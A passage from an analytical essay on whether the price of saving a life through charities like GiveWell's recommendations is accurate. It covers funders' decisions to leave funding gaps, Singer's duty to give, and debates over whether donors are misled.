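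He seems to have been right that individual giving would grow. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 reporting year (GiveWell 2026). Coefficient Giving originally committed $175 million for 2026. If it gave a similar amount in 2025, everyone else gave more than $400 million, over ten times the 2015 figure. This doesn't show that splitting caused the growth, because GiveWell had many other ways of attracting donors.

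Hoffman's broader objection was that GiveWell had assumed the worst about its own donors. He compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain by cheating. He argued that Good Ventures could have cooperated by paying in full, trusted other donors to put their money to good use elsewhere, and changed course if they started to shirk. He suggested surveying past donors to find out whether they would. Karnofsky disagreed that splitting was cheating and described it as an attempt to reach the deal Good Ventures would have struck with individual donors if it could have talked to them all.

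Hoffman's suggestion was cheap and sensible. But if donors did leave, it would have been hard to win them back, and GiveWell had tens of millions of dollars a year at stake.

### Explanations outside the dilemma

The last-dollar argument can explain the gap even if the foundation isn't hoarding and the estimated cost of saving a life is right. A foundation can believe that $5,000 saves a life and still expect to do more good by spending the money elsewhere or later. Hoffman argued that, in that case, Open Philanthropy should change how it gives. If large sums do more good per dollar, it should give its money to established institutions in its fields, and if they do less, it should give to smaller donors with good judgment. Karnofsky replied that there is no single answer about returns to scale, and that Open Philanthropy expected to beat most alternatives because it specialised in giving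 money away well.

The foundation was betting on its own future skill, which nobody could check at the time. Its reasoning also does little to support Hoffman's advice to small donors. A donor who cares mostly about children dying now, and doubts the case for animals or distant generations, can accept the price of $5,000 and reject the foundation's reason for not paying it. That donor has no reason to give to the foundation instead.

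Attracting other donors is a weaker reason, because it depends on how those donors behave. In a later part of the same series, Hoffman saw little reason to recruit more donors if the charities could not grow at the advertised price. If they could, he thought a large, visible success would attract more donors than an open gap would, and he later made the same argument for his malaria experiment. He may have been right about donors, but in 2015 the Against Malaria Foundation had little experience of working on that scale. It had completed large distributions with only two partners in two countries.

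One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Hoffman's post found it more convincing that a charity with a single donor loses its independence. They had heard of an organisation that took a researcher's offhand question as an instruction and rushed to carry it out in the hope of getting Good Ventures money. Hoffman answered, correctly, that splitting the funding hardly helps, because many of the "other" donors follow GiveWell too. The explanation also cannot account for the decision to leave the gap open, because Karnofsky had told Hoffman that independence through many funders was "not part of our reasoning".

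### What the funders did next

Good Ventures has since become much more willing to pay. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that a $1 billion commitment in July 2026 nearly doubled the total Good Ventures had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade, and calls the increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Four months later, Good Ventures added the $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028.

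In 2015 GiveWell saw other donors as a reason for a foundation to hold back, because it feared that a generous foundation would drive them away. By November 2026, Reid expected large increases in giving, from Good Ventures and from others, and treated this as a reason to spend sooner, partly so that future donors would find programmes ready to expand. The last-dollar argument supports the same conclusion. If much more money is coming, the foundation will have to go further down its list before the money runs out, so its last dollar will do less good and the bar for grants today should fall. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, an EA Forum post, reports that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell have lowered their funding thresholds.

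Most of the expected money has not arrived yet. When a reader on the EA Forum asked why Coefficient Giving was so confident, another replied that much of the evidence was private. Some of the money may come from the causes that competed with nets in 2016. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that the charity will receive part of any future gains from those investments.

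GiveWell has itself left money unspent. It held back $110 million in 2021. A commenter on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a 2026 EA Forum post by the chief executive of a charity that GiveWell has funded, noted that GiveWell granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The commenter expected the same for 2025, and published figures show that GiveWell directed $427 million that year, $189 million less than it raised. Hoarding is an unlikely explanation, since GiveWell has no family fortune to protect. A more likely one is that finding and checking good grants takes staff and time.

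A GiveWell employee in the same discussion warned against treating this as a fixed limit. Many people had assumed that GiveWell could grant no more than $500–600 million in 2026, but GiveWell roughly doubled its expected total once it expected more money. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants by the middle of the year, nearly as much as in all of 2025. But Coefficient Giving's $1 billion alone could cover most or all of GiveWell's grants for 2026, so a stranger's $5,000 donation to one of GiveWell's funds may sit unspent until 2027 or later. The donation will still add $5,000 unless Coefficient Giving reduces a later commitment because GiveWell has cash in hand, which is Shulman's problem.

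The Gates Foundation has also given up on preserving its capital. It plans to spend Gates's $200 billion over twenty years and close in 2045. That averages $10 billion a year, three times what it would cost to prevent every malaria death at $5,000 each, though the foundation has many other programmes to pay for. This is hard to call hoarding, but most of the money will still go unspent for years.

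A rough calculation slightly favours Good Ventures' own decision to wait. GiveWell thought in 2015 that the founders could expect a return of about 5% a year after inflation. At that rate, the $3,500 that would have saved one life in 2015 would have grown to about $6,000 by 2026, enough to save between 1.2 and 1.5 lives at $4,100 to $5,000 each. Allowing for inflation would strengthen the case for waiting. But the calculation compares cost estimates that GiveWell made by different methods, and it leaves out the years that people saved in 2015 would already have lived. The cost in 2026 is also low partly because governments cut their aid, which Karnofsky did not list among his reasons to wait.

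## Whether the duty to give depends on the price

Hoffman concluded from his argument about the price that charities and their supporters mislead donors about what $5,000 will do, and that people in rich countries have no strong duty to give much of their money away. He moved from the first conclusion to the second within a few sentences of his 2019 essay, but either can be true without the other. If saving a life costs $30,000, anyone who quotes $5,000 is misleading people, but a well-off person may still have a duty to pay the $30,000. Someone who rejects Peter Singer's ethics may still owe nothing even if the $5,000 figure is right.

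### Singer's principle

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) gave two versions of the principle behind his pond example. The strong version holds that if we can prevent something bad without "sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. The sacrifice is comparable if we would cause something equally bad, do something wrong in itself, or fail to promote an equally important good. The moderate version applies only to "something very bad", and only when we can prevent it without sacrificing anything "morally significant". Singer believed the strong version, but offered the moderate one to show that even this would greatly change how people live.

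Neither version mentions a price, but the price bears on two of the premises listed in the *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality*: that donations to effective charities can prevent deaths, and that we could give up many of our purchases without losing anything significant.

Under the strong version, donors must keep giving until another dollar would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieves. They reach that point sooner when saving a life costs more. At $5,000 a life they might have to move somewhere smaller, while at $100,000 they might only have to give up holidays. But the duty doesn't disappear at any price in this range, because the first few thousand dollars a year would otherwise go to things that matter very little compared with even a small chance of saving someone.

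The moderate version is harder to apply. At $100,000 a life, $5,000 buys roughly a 5% chance of saving one person. Most people would probably muddy their clothes for a 5% chance of saving a child, but they must give up $5,000 for it only if the money isn't morally significant to them. In a later postscript, Singer conceded that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid, since someone could count even fashionable clothes as morally significant without being obviously irrational.

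Singer had also considered an argument much like Hoffman's point that the foundations already have enough money. It was that if everyone in his position gave £5 to the Bengal Relief Fund, there would be enough for the refugees, so he had no duty to give more than £5. Singer replied that not everyone would give £5. He accepted that he owes less if others have given or can be expected to, but not merely because they could. On this view, the Gates Foundation's endowment affects a small donor's duty only if the foundation is going to spend it on the same thing. *More Drowning Children*, a later essay on the pond, has a version in which the water is surrounded by a thousand sociopaths who have all said they won't help, and so "might as well be furniture".

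Funging, in which a foundation gives less because a donor gives more, is a better reason to doubt the duty to give than the foundation's endowment is. If it happens, the donor's duty depends on how much good the foundation does with the money it saves.

### A trillion dollars in cash

Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk, asked readers to suppose that giving cash to very poor people was the best thing anyone could do. Giving $1,000 to each of the poorest billion would cost $1 trillion, far more than the foundations have. He thought it was reason enough to give that these people could do far more with his money than he could.

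Kaufman thought Hoffman was wrong to treat preventing deaths from one group of diseases as the only goal, because people also die of other things, suffer from illnesses that don't kill them, and have fewer options because they are poor. He also thought Hoffman was wrong to set $5,000 as the most anyone should pay to prevent a death. Kaufman agreed that at some price people could reasonably stop helping and do what makes them happy, but for effective altruists in rich countries he put that price nearer $100,000. He noted that the US government uses a figure of about $9 million.

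The $9 million is a poor guide, because a government that spends it is mostly protecting the people who pay the taxes. The $100,000 is Kaufman's judgement and wasn't derived from anything, though Myron Hedderson used the same figure in a 2026 comment on Hoffman's blog. Readers of Kaufman's post discussed running a survey on the question but found it hard to word. A student who gave away about 1% of their spending wrote that if they could only ever save one life, they would probably take out a large loan to do it. People may therefore be willing to pay far more for a single rescue than they would pay each time if the chance kept coming up.

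The cash argument is stronger, because it limits how much the price of saving a life can matter. GiveWell now thinks GiveDirectly's main cash programme does three to four times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's benchmark. If 16 times the benchmark, the figure for the Congo grant, corresponds to saving a life for $4,100, then three to four times corresponds to saving one for roughly $16,000 to $22,000. If saving a life turned out to cost more than this, donors could give cash instead and still do about as much good as saving lives at $22,000 each. This conversion depends on how one weighs extra income against a death, which GiveWell says is partly a matter of philosophical values, so someone who cares only about preventing deaths won't accept the switch.

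Alexander Gordon-Brown reached the same conclusion without any figures in the comments on Hoffman's blog. He wrote that his duty to give most of his money away depended only on there being people much worse off than him who would get more out of it. Neither argument shows that cheap chances to save lives are common, so Hoffman could still be right that "drowning children are rare", but both refute his claim that there is already enough money.

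### Forty years of giving

Suppose someone earns $80,000 a year and gives away 10% of it for 40 years. That is $8,000 a year and $320,000 in total.

| Cost per life saved | Lives saved in 40 years | Time to save one life |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 64 | 7.5 months |
| $30,000 | about 11 | 3 years 9 months |
| $100,000 | about 3 | 12 years 6 months |

The promise that such a donor will save "dozens of lives" is true only if saving a life costs about $13,000 or less, since at that price the total is two dozen. It is false at $30,000, the top of the range one commenter guessed after allowing for what large funders do. A higher price also makes other ways of helping look better. Someone who could save three lives by giving might do more good by changing jobs, and one reader of Hoffman's essay wrote that if money wasn't the problem, choosing the right career mattered more.

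The donor's sacrifice is the same in every row. They live on $72,000 a year before tax instead of $80,000, and their giving saves between 3 and 64 lives. If they sacrifice nothing of comparable importance to three lives by living on $72,000, Singer's strong principle requires the gift at $100,000 per life as well as at $5,000. At the government's figure of $9 million per life, the whole $320,000 would have about a 1 in 28 chance of saving anyone, so the case for spending it this way would be very weak. But the donor could give cash instead. GiveWell's figures imply that it costs about $330 to double a year's consumption for a person living on $2.15 a day, so $8,000 would do this for 24 people.

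### What the pond gets wrong

Kaufman agreed with Hoffman that the pond is a poor way to introduce these ideas. It leads people to expect that helping will be much cheaper than it is, and it depends on a situation in which only you can help and you must act at once. He thought there was enough real harm that nobody needed a thought experiment to see why they should help.

Singer's rescuer only gets muddy, which costs almost nothing. An EA Forum post tried to correct this by giving the rescuer a $5,000 suit, and said they must obviously still wade in. One commenter replied that this was no longer obvious, because hardly anyone owns such a suit and being unwilling to lose $5,000 is very different from being unwilling to ruin one's clothes. The commenter added that very few people give a kidney to a stranger. Singer, however, was arguing about what people should do. Still, the pond example persuades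 people because everyone already agrees that the rescuer should wade in, and fewer will agree as the suit gets more expensive.

The number of drowning children matters too. *More Drowning Children* describes a cabin beside a river that carries a drowning child past every hour. A resident who fails to save the 37th child seems much less blameworthy than someone who ignores the only child they ever see drowning, even if that one rescue costs ten times as much. If this intuition is right, not saving a child is harder to excuse when drowning children are rarer, so Hoffman's claim that they are rare may work against him. But their rarity also reduces the total demand on the donor, which was Hoffman's concern when he objected to living "like a monk".

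The same essay gives a less demanding account of the duty than Singer's. It bases the duty on what people would agree to before they knew whether they would be born rich or poor. They would want everyone to pay a modest amount into a common pot for people in terrible situations, and whoever was closest to an emergency to act for the group. On this account, being nearby or being the only person who can help matters because it determines who acts, and a child far away counts just as much. The essay concludes that, since no such pot exists, giving as if it did is "virtuous, but not obligatory".

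Singer would reject that last step for the same reason he rejected the £5 limit. The two views differ on whether you have to give more when other people don't give. Neither depends much on whether a life costs $5,000 or $30,000, since people who might be born poor would want the rich to pay either price.

### Spending close to home

Hoffman's alternative was to spend money on yourself, your friends, the people around you and your community, and on "trying specific concrete things that might have specific concrete benefits". In the 2020 revision he called this "one good thing" to spend money on, and added that people need some slack in their lives to fix the problems that caused the confusion. He recommended this because he distrusted second-hand claims. He argued that donors who respond to a mass-marketed price are paying for the claim rather than for saved lives, and that a little real good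 is better than a symbol of a lot of good. He thought donors should be even more sceptical when the same people promise still better returns from projects that are harder to check.

A LessWrong commenter supported this by comparing donating to shopping. The commenter, a software engineer in San Francisco, had to work more than 12 days to earn $5,000. A shopper who spends that much can complain if the product doesn't arrive, but a donor never meets the child and can't tell whether anyone was saved. The commenter thought people might do better to improve their own surroundings, where they can see the results.

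Doubts about the reliability of aid experts weaken Singer's argument more than doubts about price do. Singer accepted that if we can judge better how to help people nearby, that is a reason to help them first. He thought this reason no longer applied because expert observers could direct aid to Bengal almost as well as we could help someone on our own block. He also wrote that we have no duty to give aid that is unlikely to be effective. So if the experts are unreliable enough, we have no duty to give through them, whatever price they quote.

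GiveWell had worried about weak evidence long before Hoffman's essay. Its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that the world would be worse off if nearly all altruists put nearly all their resources into helping people they knew little about. It also gives a rule for how far to trust a rough estimate. Suppose you initially expect an action to have a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone then estimates its value at *X*, with an error whose standard deviation is *s*. If both distributions are normal, your new best guess should be *X*/(1 + *s*²). For an estimate of 10, that is 5 if *s* is 1, but only about 0.1 if *s* is 10.

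The rule supports Hoffman's distrust of shaky claims, but it also shows the value of better evidence. Reducing the error from 10 to 1 makes the same estimate count for fifty times as much. A donor who distrusts the price therefore has a good reason to check it or pay someone else to do so. One EA Forum commenter made this objection without the mathematics, writing that if abstractions mislead people, donors should read the evaluations, meet the people who do the work and spend time with those it is meant to help. The commenter added that staying within your own circle seemed "a bit like giving up".

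Few donors can do all of that. In a later LessWrong discussion of Hoffman's criticisms, one commenter thought people would always end up deferring to specialists, because nobody has time to study everything. It then matters whether the specialists ever report bad news, and GiveWell has done so several times. It named No Lean Season, which lent money to seasonal migrants in Bangladesh, a top charity at the end of 2017, but removed it after early results from a new study suggested that the loans had not led more people to migrate. GiveWell also stopped supporting chlorine dispensers for drinking water in Malawi and Uganda after independent data showed a significant gap in the programme's reach.

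Local projects are easier to observe, but they rarely get this kind of test, and people can easily deceive themselves about how much good they do. Local projects also mostly help people who are already well off. An $8,000 gift to a friend who earns $80,000 raises the friend's income by a tenth for a year. The gift would need a remarkable effect to do as much good as doubling the consumption of 24 very poor people, even if the charity wasted half the money. Hoffman's advice makes most sense for a donor who knows of an unusually good local project that nobody else will fund.

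### Whether donors are being misled

In the version he posted to LessWrong as Benquo, Hoffman called the estimates "severely distorted" and told readers to treat them as marketing copy "designed to control your behavior". In the current text he keeps the comparison to marketing copy but directs the charge at the process that brings the numbers to people's attention, which he compares to advertising. A LessWrong commenter replied that GiveWell might sincerely believe its reasoning even if it was wrong, and that an honest mistake is different from an attempt to control anyone. The former GiveWell employee on the EA Forum, who thought the estimates were probably too optimistic, made the better point that GiveWell works hard on these numbers and uses them to make decisions, which it wouldn't do if they existed only to attract donors. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, also relies on GiveWell's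 estimates when it says how many lives its funding has saved.

GiveWell has also spent years arguing against cost-per-life claims that really were advertising. GiveWell (2017) quotes the claim that $100 given to the charity Nothing But Nets saves ten lives, and explains that such figures don't measure the true cost of saving a life. The claim implies $10 a life, while GiveWell's own figure for nets is $5,500, or 550 times as much.

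In guidance from September 2026, GiveWell repeats its warning that the estimates "should not be taken literally". It says it publishes them to compare grants and to make sure its staff think through the relevant issues. The uncertainty is considerable even for one programme. GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life with vitamin A supplements at $1,000 to $8,500, depending on the place, and calls the case for the supplements "much less straightforward than it initially seems".

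The warning protects GiveWell from the charge of lying, but it does little for donors who never see it. The LessWrong commenter who made the shopping comparison worried that donors hear they are responsible for someone's death if they don't give $5,000, while critics who challenge this hear only that $5,000 is a plausible estimate and an important message. The commenter thought this could happen by accident, with different people making the two claims. In another commenter's account, newcomers discover the pond and the low price, get excited and spread the word, and by the time they learn that things are more complicated, a new wave is repeating the simple version.

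Hoffman was asked for an example of one person making both claims, and he pointed to a commenter in the same thread. The commenter had agreed that Good Ventures could fund every chance to save a life at $5,000, and had also written that "you or I" could currently save a life for that amount. Both statements can be true if Good Ventures chooses to leave those chances open, but not if it will fund whatever the small donor doesn't, a possibility the commenter hadn't addressed.

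GiveWell does deal with it. In GiveWell (2021), a guide to its impact figures last updated in November 2025, it tells staff not to imply that a donation will accomplish more than they expect. It rounds the cost per life up to the nearest $500. It also tells donors that it adjusts its own grants in response to their gifts, so a gift for vitamin A supplements may in effect buy malaria nets. GiveWell leaves this effect out of the published cost per life because it can't predict where each donation will end up, and because it thinks donors want to know what their money does within the programme they chose.

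The simplification is reasonable, and GiveWell discloses it. The charge of misleading donors is much stronger against the Centre for Effective Altruism, which turned the same kind of estimate into a statement about what "you will probably" do and left out the warning.
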